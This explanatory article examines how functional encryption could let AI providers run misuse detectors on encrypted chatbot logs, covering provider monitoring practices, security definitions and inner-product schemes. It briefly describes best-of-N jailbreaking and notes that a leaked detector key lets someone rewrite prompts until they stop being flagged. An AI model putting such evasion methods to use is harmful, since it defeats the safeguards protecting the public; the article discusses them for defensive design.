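# Functional encryption for detecting misuse in AI usage logs

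## Misuse monitoring and the idea of a key that reveals only one result

Functional encryption (FE) is encryption in which a special key, called a functional key, gives its holder one chosen result about an encrypted message and nothing more. With ordinary encryption, someone who has the key can read the whole message, and someone without it learns little beyond the message's length. The holder of a functional key might learn whether an encrypted photograph contains a particular face without seeing the photograph, or learn the total of a column of encrypted salaries without seeing any one salary. Cryptographers have worked on the idea since about 2005, mostly as theory.

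Companies that offer AI chatbots could use such a key to detect misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep usage logs, which contain users' prompts, the model's replies and account details. They search these logs for people who plan violence, break into computers or run frauds. To do this they use misuse detectors, which are functions that take one or more conversations and return a score or a flag for harmful use. At present, a company generally needs a conversation in readable form to run a detector on it. With functional encryption, it could in principle store only encrypted conversations and hold a key that yields the detector's verdict on each.

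Nobody appears to have published a system that applies functional encryption to AI usage logs. The evidence on whether it could work comes from theory, experiments with image classifiers, and research on analyzing messages privately.

### How providers search conversations now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes how software flags conversations and accounts for trained reviewers to read. The software includes classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material. Reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses reviewers because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent. People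 ask about violence because of the news, or for a novel or a history essay, but a few are planning it.

A reviewer can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer investigation, or decide that the user broke the rules. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and does not require the user to have stated a target, a means and a time.

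That threshold was tested in June 2025, when OpenAI's software detected an account, reviewers read the material, and the company banned the user. OpenAI later wrote to a Canadian minister that it had not gone to the police because it had seen no credible and imminent planning. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police allege that the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge the following February. The software found the account in good time, but people then had the difficult task of judging from the text how serious the user was. A scheme that gave reviewers only a flag, without the text, would leave them with less evidence for that judgment.

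In a Florida case, by contrast, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, according to a police affidavit described in TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Local police identified the woman, found that the user had been sending her anonymous messages, and arrested the user in May 2026. The user pleaded guilty in August to stalking and making electronic threats, and received eight years of probation.

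Anthropic has been more explicit about why it stores conversations instead of scanning each one on arrival and discarding it. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in effect since 9 June 2026, the company keeps all prompts and outputs of its most capable class of models for 30 days. The rule also applies to business customers who previously had zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor replies after answering a request. Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each variation may look like an odd question on its own, so the attack becomes recognizable only when the provider can see that a few hundred arrived in one afternoon. Anthropic makes the same point about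 espionage and data extortion campaigns.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read these retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

The questions and answers accompanying Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (27 March 2026; answers updated 5 May) say that human reviewers read a subset of chats, both to improve the company's services and to enforce its rules on prohibited use. Users can stop reviewers from reading their chats for service improvement by turning off a setting called Keep Activity. Google still uses those chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers".

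How long the text is kept varies a good deal, even between products of one company. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, lists the retention periods for ChatGPT users in Europe, and Anthropic's undated *How long do you store my data?* lists those for its consumer plans.

| Service | Date of policy | Ordinary chats | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, Europe | 24 August 2026 | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Content or accounts banned for breaking the rules, with no fixed limit |
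| Anthropic: Claude consumer plans | Undated | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Flagged chats for 2 years, their safety scores for 7 |
| Anthropic: most capable models, business customers formerly without retention | In effect 9 June 2026 | 30 days | Flagged chats, and whatever the law requires |
| Google: Gemini Apps | Notice 27 March 2026; questions and answers 5 May 2026 | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Chats that reviewers have read, for 3 years, even if the user deletes them |

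Anthropic may keep the safety score of a flagged chat for five years longer than the chat itself, so the company evidently finds the score useful without the conversation. A functional key would give the company only the score from the start.

### Who else can read what a detector can read

If a misuse detector can read a log, other people may be able to read it too. OpenAI says on an undated help page that authorised staff and outside service providers may open users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, and improve its models unless the user has opted out. The company limits access to those who need it and logs each access. These controls are sensible, but the company sets them itself and can revise them.

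Companies read many conversations for the last of the four reasons. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand, though it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their chats. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. This review is not misuse monitoring, but it is relevant because a company that holds readable conversations for one purpose can use them for another.

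Courts also read chatbot conversations. TechSpot, drawing on a *Washington Post* review, counts 12 public court cases in two years that cite them, and there are probably more, since much evidence never becomes public. In one case, a teenager sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health, and the defence lawyers obtained the teenager's ChatGPT history, including a question about what a father had meant by a remark on the settlement money. Chatbot conversations generally lack the legal privilege that covers conversations with a lawyer or therapist. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is very few compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Police can also find chats by searching a suspect's phone, and encrypting the provider's log would not prevent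 this.

An intruder who copies a readable log gets every conversation in it and any account details stored with the text. For ChatGPT, these can include a name, payment information, an IP address and an approximate location. If the log were encrypted, an intruder who copied it and a functional key would get only the verdicts.

Providers have noticed the conflict, largely because their business customers complained about it. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system named Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse across related conversations, and OpenAI receives an alert that gives the category and severity of the problem, but its staff do not see the text. The customer sees the full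 alert and may choose to share more, for instance to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

Anthropic followed in September with its own offer, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The logs can again be kept in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and sends any flags straight to the customer's security staff. Both offers are for organisations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing its system with early customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that the system does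 not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

OpenAI proposes to receive only a category and a severity, without the text, which is very close to what a functional key would give it. But neither company mentions functional encryption in its announcement, and a different technology is more likely. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, lists encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation as the means to such guardrails. Confidential computing relies on secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program they run. An enclave decrypts the conversation, runs the detector and releases the verdict. The text is briefly readable inside the chip, and the user has to trust the chip's maker and the people who update the program.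 Functional encryption would produce the detector's verdict directly from the encrypted text, without making the text readable at any point.

### Four algorithms and three parties

The formal study of functional encryption begins with *Functional encryption* (Boneh, Sahai and Waters, 2011). Its first concrete example is a monitoring problem. A cloud service stores encrypted images, and law enforcement requires it to search them for a particular face. The service needs a restricted key that decrypts the images containing that face and reveals nothing about the rest. Under the older view of encryption, a key decrypts everything or nothing, which rules out a key like this.

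A functional encryption scheme has four algorithms. For a chatbot, three parties run them: the user, whose device encrypts the conversation; the provider, which stores the encrypted log and wants to detect misuse; and a key authority, which decides what the provider may learn.

1. Setup. The key authority runs this once. It produces public parameters *pp*, which anyone may have, and a master secret key *mk*, which the authority keeps to itself.
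2. Key generation. The authority takes *mk* and the description *k* of a function, for example a particular misuse detector, and produces a functional key *sk* for it. The provider receives this key.
3. Encryption. The user's device takes *pp* and the conversation *x* and produces a ciphertext *c*, which goes into the log.
4. Decryption. The provider applies *sk* to *c* and obtains *y* = *F*(*k*, *x*), the result of the chosen function on the conversation.

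If *k* describes the function *f*, the provider gets *f*(*x*), not *x*. Boneh and colleagues require *y* to equal *f*(*x*) with probability 1, for every function and message that the scheme supports. They also want the provider to learn nothing else about *x*. This second requirement proved much harder to define precisely than it looks, and most of their paper is about how to define it.

Suppose the detector returns 1 for a conversation that looks like an attempt to build malware and 0 for any other. A user asks for help with a cake recipe. The user's device encrypts the exchange under *pp*, the provider applies its key and gets 0, and that is all the provider ever knows about the cake, apart from the length of the text. The length is a deliberate concession. Boneh and colleagues include in their definition an "empty key", available to everybody, which stands for whatever a ciphertext gives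 away on purpose, and the length of the message is their standard case. (The model itself had to read the recipe question in order to answer it, so the arrangement protects little unless the provider also runs the model in a way that hides prompts from its own staff.)

Encryption uses only the public parameters and the conversation. It doesn't depend on which functional keys exist, so the authority can issue a new key next year that works on conversations from this year. This is attractive to a provider because when investigators learn of a new kind of attack, they can ask for a key to a new detector and run it over the old log. But when a user types a message, nobody can say what someone will later be able to learn from it, because that depends on which keys the authority agrees to make.

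The most extreme function a key could compute is the one that returns the message unchanged. Boneh and colleagues use it to show that ordinary public-key encryption is a special case of their definition. In a chatbot log, a key for that function would decrypt every conversation. A provider that held the master secret key could create such a key whenever it liked, so a key authority that is just another department of the provider would add little protection.

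The cryptography is easy if there are only a few permitted functions and everybody knows them in advance. In what Boneh and colleagues call a brute force construction, whoever encrypts the message first computes the result of every function on the list, then encrypts each result under its own ordinary public key. A functional key is the private key for one of those results. The parameters and the ciphertext grow in proportion to the number of functions, which is practical for five detectors but not for a million. A more serious drawback for misuse monitoring is that the user's device would have to run all the detectors, which would give the people they are meant to catch access to their contents. New detectors also would not work on old logs. The harder schemes are designed to avoid these limits.

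In the version of the face-search example above, the key releases the whole image when the face appears. The paper also mentions a key that reveals an image blurred everywhere except for the target face. A misuse detector could work in either way. A key could release the full conversation whenever the detector flags it, which would suit the current practice at OpenAI and Google, where reviewers read the flagged exchange in context. But each false alarm would then expose an innocent person's entire conversation. A key that releases only the flag avoids this, but someone else would have to find out what happened, perhaps the customer's own security staff, as in Anthropic's scheme for businesses.

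So far *x* has been a piece of text. But functional encryption schemes compute on numbers, and the more practical ones permit only simple arithmetic. A detector for conversations would therefore typically start with an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds long, that represents the meaning of a text. A language model produces these lists and gives similar ones to texts with similar meanings. The user's device would encrypt the embedding, and the functional key would yield a misuse score, such as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries.

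### Other techniques with similar aims

Functional encryption and fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) both allow a computer to run a function on encrypted data, but they differ in who can read the result. Under FHE, the result stays encrypted until someone with the decryption key opens it. The same key would also decrypt the conversation.

FHE is awkward for misuse monitoring because whoever holds the key can decrypt both the conversation and the verdict. If the user holds it, the provider can compute a verdict but must ask the user it suspects to decrypt the result. If the provider holds it, the provider can read every conversation, so the encryption gives users no privacy from the provider. FHE works well when the person who supplies the data also wants the answer, as when a patient sends an encrypted scan to a diagnostic service, but a misuse detector produces its answer for someone other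 than the user. A third party could hold the FHE key and promise to decrypt only verdicts, but it would have to take part each time the provider wanted a result, whereas a key authority in functional encryption can issue a key once and then go offline.

In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. A user and a provider could use it to run a secret detector on a secret conversation so that only the provider learns the flag. Two servers under separate management could do the same on the user's behalf. MPC can handle any function in principle, and it needs no master secret key. But the parties must exchange messages for every computation, which is a burden when the log holds billions of conversations and the provider wants to recheck old ones.

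Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a published result, usually by adding noise. A provider could use it to publish the share of conversations that concern malware without revealing whether a given user's conversation was among them. It is poorly suited to identifying an individual user who is writing malware, because that requires a result that changes noticeably with that user's conversation.

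## What the security definitions guarantee

In the cake-recipe example, the provider gets a 0 and should learn nothing else apart from the length of the text. Cryptographers define "nothing else" in two main ways. One uses a guessing game, and well-designed schemes meet this definition. The other requires that the key holder could have worked out everything it learns from the permitted results alone. The second is closer to what a user would want, but no scheme can achieve it for every function with unlimited keys and messages. Both definitions treat whoever holds the functional keys as the attacker, whether that is the provider, a curious employee, or an intruder who has copied the keys. They do not model the person who misuses the chatbot.

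### A guessing game

Boneh and colleagues set out the game, usually called indistinguishability, between an attacker and a challenger who runs the scheme honestly.

1. The challenger runs setup, gives the attacker the public parameters and keeps the master secret key.
2. The attacker asks for functional keys for any functions it likes, and may study each key before choosing the next.
3. The attacker submits two messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁. Every key it holds must give the same result on both.
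4. The challenger encrypts one of the two and hands over the ciphertext.
5. The attacker may ask for more keys, under the same condition, and finally outputs 0 or 1 as its guess.

The attacker's advantage is the probability that it outputs 1 when the challenger encrypted *m*₀ minus the probability that it outputs 1 when the challenger encrypted *m*₁. An attacker that guesses blindly has an advantage of zero. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the keys get longer.

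Without the condition in step 3, no scheme could be secure. Suppose the attacker holds the key to a malware detector and submits two requests, one for ransomware and one for a cake recipe. It applies the key to the ciphertext, gets a 1, and knows that the challenger encrypted the request for ransomware. The condition excludes this pair because the attacker would win the game by learning only what the key is meant to reveal.

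A scheme that is secure in this game therefore lets a provider with only the detector's key learn whether a conversation is flagged, but hides other differences between conversations of the same length. The provider cannot tell a cake recipe from a letter about a divorce if the detector returns 0 for both. If the detector flags both a student's homework on computer viruses and a working attack, the provider also cannot tell them apart.

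Each additional key narrows the protection, because the two messages in the game must give the same result under every key. In their later survey, Boneh and colleagues say the main obstacle to building secure schemes is collusion, in which people combine their keys to learn something that none of the keys should reveal. A provider with many detectors can combine keys without colluding with anyone. With 20 yes-or-no detectors, it can see up to 2²⁰ (about a million) different patterns of verdicts, and the game protects only the differences between conversations with the same pattern. If the detectors return fine-grained scores, few pairs of real conversations will match on all of them.

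### A scheme that passes the game and shows the key holder everything

The game has a flaw, which Boneh and colleagues demonstrate with a one-way permutation. This is a function π that scrambles each message, never gives two messages the same result, and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose π(*x*) is all the key holder may learn. A sensible scheme would encrypt π(*x*), but a poor one could encrypt *x* itself, give the key holder an ordinary decryption key, and rely on the key holder's software to compute π(*x*) afterwards. The key holder could then read every message in full.

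The foolish scheme still satisfies the definition. No two messages share a value of π, so an attacker who has the key can only submit the same message twice, which leaves nothing to guess. An attacker who doesn't ask for the key has only an ordinary encryption to attack and cannot win either, as Barbosa and Farshim point out in *On the Semantic Security of Functional Encryption Schemes*.

This flaw does little harm for a detector that returns a flag. An attacker could submit the recipe and the divorce letter, which both get a 0, decrypt the ciphertext with the foolish scheme's key, and win, so that scheme fails the game. The flaw matters when the result identifies the message uniquely and privacy depends on the result being hard to reverse. Hash matching, which OpenAI uses to find known prohibited files, can come close to this. For example, a key might return a file's cryptographic fingerprint,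 which the provider then looks up in a list. Nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint, so no attacker can submit a valid pair of different files, and the scheme could pass the game while showing the provider every file. A key that returned only "match" or "no match" would not have this problem.

### What the key holder could have worked out from the results

The stronger definition, simulation security, rules out the foolish scheme. The survey by Boneh and colleagues gives an example close to misuse detection: a user hands a mail service a key that returns 1 if an encrypted email is spam and 0 if it isn't. (There the user holds the master secret key and chooses the filter, whereas a misuse detector works against the wishes of some users.)

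An attacker here is any efficient program that receives the public parameters, some functional keys and a ciphertext, and outputs a claim about the message. The scheme is secure if for every such attacker there is a simulator, an efficient program that can output the same claim from the public parameters and the permitted results, without the ciphertext. For example, if an employee with the malware key claims that an encrypted conversation mentions Lisbon, someone who knows only "not flagged, 2,400 characters" must be able to make that claim with the same success, which means the ciphertext added nothing. The foolish scheme fails this test because its key holder recovers a random *x* every time, while a simulator that has only π(*x*) would have to invert π to do so.

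The 2011 version of this definition was itself flawed because it lets the simulator generate the public parameters too. Barbosa and Farshim noticed that the simulator could then keep a secret shortcut for reversing a function that a real attacker cannot reverse, so some plainly insecure schemes still satisfy it. Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wee, in *Functional Encryption with Bounded Collusions via Multi-Party Computation*, use a version in which honest setup generates the parameters. The simulator must then forge the ciphertext, and any keys the attacker requests later, from the permitted results. A scheme is secure if no efficient test can distinguish these forgeries from real ciphertexts and keys.

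### Why no scheme can do this in general

Boneh and colleagues proved that simulation security cannot be achieved even for identity-based encryption, a simple case in which each key decrypts the messages addressed to one name. The proof is a counting argument that starts with a functional key *L* bits long.

1. The attacker picks *L* + 128 random bits and has each one encrypted as a separate message to the same name.
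2. It receives all the ciphertexts, and only then asks for the key to that name.
3. It decrypts everything and checks the bits.

In the real scheme this works. The simulator, however, has to produce the ciphertexts in step 2 before it knows any of the bits. Once it learns them, it must find an *L*-bit key that makes those ciphertexts decrypt correctly. There are only 2ᴸ possible keys, so the ciphertexts can decrypt to at most 2ᴸ different strings, while the attacker chose among 2ᴸ⁺¹²⁸. The chance that a suitable key exists is therefore at most one in 2¹²⁸. (The full proof adds a step in which the attacker uses a hash of the ciphertexts to show that the simulator fixed them before it learned anything.) The original proof used an idealised hash function. De Caro and Iovino recount in *On the Power of Rewinding Simulators in Functional Encryption* that Bellare and O'Neill later extended it to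 the standard model, which has no such idealisation.

For a provider, the names correspond to detectors and the bits to verdicts. Suppose the provider has stored ten million conversations and then obtains a key for a new detector. If the verdicts could be arbitrary, the simulator would have to encode all ten million in that key. A scheme would therefore need keys with at least as many bits as there are conversations in the log, which grows every day.

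The attacker in the proof decrypts only what its key allows, so the result is not an attack on anyone's privacy. But it does mean the provider cannot prove, by this standard, that the key reveals nothing more. De Caro and Iovino tried to make such a proof possible by letting the simulator restart the attacker and learn from requests the attacker would make in other runs. That removes the obstacle for identity-based encryption, but for general functions the total number of message bits still cannot exceed the length of a key.

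A second limit is that when an attacker collects *q* keys before receiving a ciphertext, the ciphertext must grow with *q*. The proof treats a message as the seed of a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the seed. Each functional key returns the output at one point, so the simulator must forge a ciphertext that decrypts to *q* random-looking values, which nobody can compress into a shorter ciphertext. De Caro, Iovino and colleagues (2013), in *On the Achievability of Simulation-Based Security for Functional Encryption*, showed that the limit remains even if the attacker must choose all its keys and messages at once. They also proved that a ciphertext must be at least as long as the longest result a general scheme can return. This matters for a key that releases a whole flagged conversation, but not for one that returns a one-bit flag.

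The second limit looks less serious for misuse monitoring, because misuse detectors are not pseudorandom functions, and a fraud detector and a slightly better one will mostly agree. The proof rules out a scheme that handles every possible function with unlimited keys, but not schemes that handle fewer functions or fewer keys. Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma in *On the Practical Security of Inner Product Functional Encryption*: no scheme can meet the strong, general definitions, and the definitions that schemes can meet restrict how people may use the schemes.

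### Schemes with a limit on the keys

Gorbunov and colleagues' scheme works for any efficiently computable function and has simulation security for up to *q* functional keys, where *q* is fixed at setup. It needs only ordinary public-key encryption and a common kind of random-number generator.

The construction runs many copies of an older scheme that is safe with one functional key but breaks completely with two. The user's device splits the message into shares, so that any small group of shares reveals nothing, and spreads the computation over the copies. Each functional key opens a random subset of the copies, just enough to recover one result. If two keys open the same copy, an attacker who holds both may break it and get a share. With the chosen parameters, *q* keys almost never overlap often enough to expose the message, but this guarantee does not hold for more than *q* keys.

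A provider using such a scheme would have to choose the limit before the first user encrypts anything. A limit of 100 would last about two years if the provider added one detector a week, and every retrained version of a classifier counts as a new detector. The provider could then start again with fresh parameters, but the new keys would not decrypt the old log. A higher limit makes the ciphertexts larger. The number of conversations is also limited unless the authority issues all the keys before any messages are encrypted.

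*Impossibility of Simulation Secure Functional Encryption Even with Random Oracles* (Agrawal, Koppula and Waters, 2018) studies whether a random oracle could lift these limits. A random oracle is an idealised hash function that everyone can query and that returns a random answer to each new query. The simulator fills part of a ciphertext with random bits. Once it receives the permitted result, it sets the oracle's answer so that those bits decrypt to that result. The paper uses this technique to build a scheme that supports unlimited messages and a number of keys set in advance, even if the keys are issued after the messages are encrypted. This is close to what a provider with a large log and a moderate number of detectors would want.

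Simulation security remains impossible with unlimited keys, whether the attacker receives them before a single message or after many. The attacker in the proof decrypts messages it has encrypted itself to learn which oracle answers decryption usually needs. It can then decrypt most of the results without consulting the oracle, so the simulator has too few chances to adjust the answers. This impossibility result contradicted a theorem that De Caro and colleagues had stated for general functions, and they revised it. The positive result is also weaker in practice, because real software has to replace the oracle with a hash function, and the first counting argument then applies again. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters suggest that secure hardware could replace the oracle, and that a scheme with a real hash function might still provide some protection that nobody yet knows how to define.

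A provider can also restrict the functions and leave the number of keys unlimited. In *Adaptive Simulation Security for Inner Product Functional Encryption*, Agrawal, Libert and colleagues proved simulation security for weighted sums, the simplest detectors, with one ciphertext and unlimited keys before and after it. Their simulator uses linear algebra to find a dummy message with the right sums for all the keys issued so far, and builds any later corrections into the new keys. The counting argument still rules out simulation security for many ciphertexts followed by new keys. Gay proved a similar guarantee for sums of products of pairs of numbers, against an attacker who chooses the message before requesting any keys.

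The order of events therefore matters a good deal. This is how simulation security stands without a random oracle:

| When the authority issues keys | Number of keys | Stored conversations | Any function | Weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | Limit fixed in advance | Unlimited | Possible | Possible |
| Before the conversations | Unlimited | Unlimited | Impossible | Possible |
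| After the conversations | Limit fixed in advance | Limit fixed in advance | Possible | Possible |
| After the conversations | Even a few | Unlimited | Impossible | Impossible |

A provider can have the strong guarantee if it runs fixed detectors on new conversations, but not if it obtains a new detector and runs it over an old log of unlimited size. In that case it would have to rely on the guessing game, which doesn't limit the number of conversations. That seems acceptable for a detector that returns a flag, because the game's known failures involve results that must be hard to reverse to protect privacy. De Caro and colleagues also showed how to convert any general scheme that passes the game into one with simulation security, within the limits on keys and messages. Their conversion adds hidden slots to the messages and keys, which honest users leave unused and the simulator uses to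 set the results.

### Prompts written after the detectors

Many early proofs give only selective security, in which the attacker must name its messages before it sees the public parameters or any key. With adaptive security, it can choose them at any time. (Authors also use "adaptive" for keys requested after the ciphertext, which is a separate matter.)

Users write their prompts after the parameters and detectors exist, and those prompts can depend on both. The provider also has some influence over the messages, because it trains the model that writes the replies. A dishonest provider could in principle steer the replies towards text on which its keys reveal more than they should, and a proof of selective security does not rule this out. In *From Selective to Adaptive Security in Functional Encryption*, Ananth, Brakerski and colleagues consider selective security too restrictive for many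 realistic uses.

One way to prove adaptive security from selective security is to guess the message in advance. The guess is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ for a message of *n* bits. That probability may be high enough for a 20-bit message, but not for a 500-character prompt, which has about 4,000 bits.

Ananth and colleagues found a better way to turn selective security into adaptive security, using two layers of encryption. For each message, the user's device creates a fresh master key for an inner scheme, encrypts the message with it, and encrypts the key under an outer scheme. The outer scheme encrypts only random keys, which the device could have drawn before anyone wrote a message, so it needs only selective security. The inner scheme has to protect just one message, which is much easier. A functional key for the outer scheme yields a functional key for the inner one, which yields the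 result. The conversion needs no new assumptions, but the outer scheme must be able to compute complicated functions. Schemes that compute only weighted sums can't use it, so researchers had to prove adaptive security for them directly. According to Agrawal, Libert and colleagues, the first practical schemes for weighted sums, from 2015, were only selectively secure, and an adaptively secure scheme was published in 2016.

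### What remains visible

Neither definition requires a scheme to hide the length of a message. In the guessing game both messages must be equally long, and in the simulation definition the simulator receives the length. Length can hint at what a logged conversation contains, since one of 40,000 characters is unlikely to be a simple factual question. Barbosa and Farshim treat length and the identity of a message's recipient as potential leakage that a scheme's designer must declare.

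The definitions also don't protect account details or times, unless the user's device puts them into the encrypted message. The provider still sees who sent each conversation, from which address and at what hour. Such details can reveal a lot. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) inferred the topics of users' prompts from the size and timing of data packets in encrypted chatbot traffic from 28 models. Microsoft's account of the same work, also titled *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes an earlier attack in which Weiss and colleagues recovered the lengths of individual tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Both attacks relied on watching replies as they streamed across a network. A log that holds one ciphertext for a whole conversation would reveal less to such attackers than a log that stores each piece of a reply separately with its time.

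The detector is not secret from the key holder either. Boneh and colleagues note that anyone with a functional key can encrypt messages of their choice and see what the key returns. If a key leaked, a fraudster could rewrite a prompt until the detector stopped flagging it.

Finally, neither definition limits which functions the key authority may approve or how much their results reveal. Under both, the authority could approve a function that returns the whole conversation.

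## Which detectors can be computed on encrypted conversations

A provider would probably like a key for the misuse detector it already runs, which is often a language model with billions of weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Functional encryption can't yet evaluate such a model in a reasonable time. The schemes that run on ordinary computers compute either a weighted sum of encrypted numbers or a weighted sum of products of two encrypted numbers. *SoK* (Panzade and Takabi, 2022), a survey of machine learning with functional encryption, sorts the existing work into these two groups. A broader survey of privacy technologies for AI, also titled *SoK* (2025), still describes the schemes as often limited to these two computations.

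Two other constructions can handle any function. One makes the user's device run the detectors before it encrypts anything, and the other depends on program obfuscation, which so far works only for toy programs.

### Weighted sums

General-purpose schemes were far too slow in 2015, so Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues looked for one useful function that they could compute quickly. In *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products*, they chose the inner product, or weighted sum. In one of their examples, a teacher holds a key for a course in which tests count for 60%, quizzes for 30% and a project for 10%. The teacher can use this key to compute Alice's course grade of 87 from her encrypted marks without learning the individual marks.

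A misuse detector can have the same form. Suppose the user's device finds 3 mentions of avoiding antivirus software, 1 mention of a university course and 2 named companies in a conversation, and encrypts these counts as the list *x* = (3, 1, 2). The detector's weights are *y* = (2, −1, 4), so a university course counts slightly in the user's favour. The score is 2·3 − 1·1 + 4·2 = 13, and the provider should learn only this number about the list.

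The scheme uses a group, here a very large set of elements that a computer can multiply together. Every element is a power of one fixed element *g*. Computing *g*^*a* from *a* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *a* from *g*^*a* if *a* is large and random. The exponent *a* is called the discrete logarithm of *g*^*a*.

1. Setup. The key authority picks a random secret number *s*ᵢ for each feature. These numbers form the master secret key. It publishes *h*ᵢ = *g*^(*s*ᵢ) for each feature.
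2. Key generation. For a detector with weights *y*, the authority computes *k* = *s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + … and gives this single number to the provider, along with the weights.
3. Encryption. The user's device picks a fresh random number *r*. It stores *c*₀ = *g*^*r* and, for each feature, *c*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ^*r* · *g*^(*x*ᵢ).
4. Decryption. The provider raises each *c*ᵢ to the power *y*ᵢ, multiplies the results together and divides by *c*₀^*k*. This gives *g*^(*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …), and the provider then works out the exponent.

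This works because each *c*ᵢ equals *g*^(*rs*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ). After the provider applies the weights and multiplies, the exponent is *r*(*s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + …) plus the score. The sum in brackets is *k*, so dividing by *c*₀^*k* = *g*^(*rk*) removes the first part and leaves only the score in the exponent.

An example with small numbers can be checked by hand. If the authority's secrets are (4, 6, 5), then *k* = 2·4 − 1·6 + 4·5 = 22. The device picks *r* = 3 and stores *g*³, followed by *g*¹⁵, *g*¹⁹ and *g*¹⁷ for the three features. The provider combines the last three into an exponent of 2·15 − 19 + 4·17 = 79, then subtracts 3·22 = 66 to get *g*¹³. In a real system the secrets would be random numbers of about 256 bits, and the provider would see only the group elements, not their exponents.

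The provider still has to recover 13 from *g*¹³. This requires solving a discrete logarithm, the same problem whose difficulty protects the authority's secrets, and the provider can do it only because 13 is small. It can try *g*, *g*², *g*³ and so on until it finds a match, or use a faster standard algorithm that needs roughly √*N* steps for *N* possible scores.

The more coarsely the provider rounds its numbers, the less this limit matters. If an embedding has 1,000 entries, and each entry and each weight is rounded to a whole number between −127 and 127, the score lies between about −16 million and 16 million, and the algorithm needs only about 6,000 steps. With 32-bit numbers, there would be about 2⁷³ possible scores, and the search would take around 100 billion steps for every conversation. A simple detector usually still works with numbers rounded to eight bits, so the limit is only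 an inconvenience for weighted sums. It matters more for detectors that multiply encrypted numbers together, because each multiplication roughly doubles the number of digits in the result.

Abdalla and colleagues avoid the discrete logarithm in a second version of the scheme, which relies on learning with errors, the problem of solving a large system of linear equations when each answer contains a small random error. Decryption removes the errors by rounding, so the scores can be much larger. The public parameters are also much larger, because each feature needs thousands of published numbers instead of one. The second version may still be the better choice for a log that a provider keeps for years, because a large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms and decrypt every conversation stored under the first version. Cryptographers expect learning with errors to resist such a machine.

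The first version's security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that no efficient program, given *g*^*a* and *g*^*b*, can distinguish *g*^(*ab*) from a random element. Suppose an attacker in the guessing game submits the feature lists (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 1), which both score 13. In the proof, Abdalla and colleagues replace the encrypted list with a random blend, *u* times the first plus (1 − *u*) times the second. For *u* = 2 the blend is (1, 1, 3), which also scores 13. Every key the attacker may hold gives the same result on the blend as on the original lists, and because *u* is random, the blend does not reveal which list the challenger chose. An attacker who could detect the replacement could also break the assumption. The proof allows any number of keys but gives only selective security, and a provider with enough different keys could solve for the features themselves.

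The scheme needs little compute or storage. A functional key is one number, and a ciphertext has one group element per feature plus one more. On an elliptic curve, a ciphertext for 1,000 features takes about 32 kilobytes, several times the size of a page of text. Decryption should take a fraction of a second.

*OnePath* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses weighted sums to evaluate a decision tree, which is more flexible than a weighted sum alone. A decision tree is a series of questions such as "is feature 7 greater than 20?", in which each answer determines the next question. *OnePath* rewrites each comparison as a linear equation, computes it with the second, more general form of Abdalla and colleagues' scheme, and evaluates only the questions on the path the data takes. Evaluation takes less than 50 milliseconds on trees of practical size, and the user can be offline.

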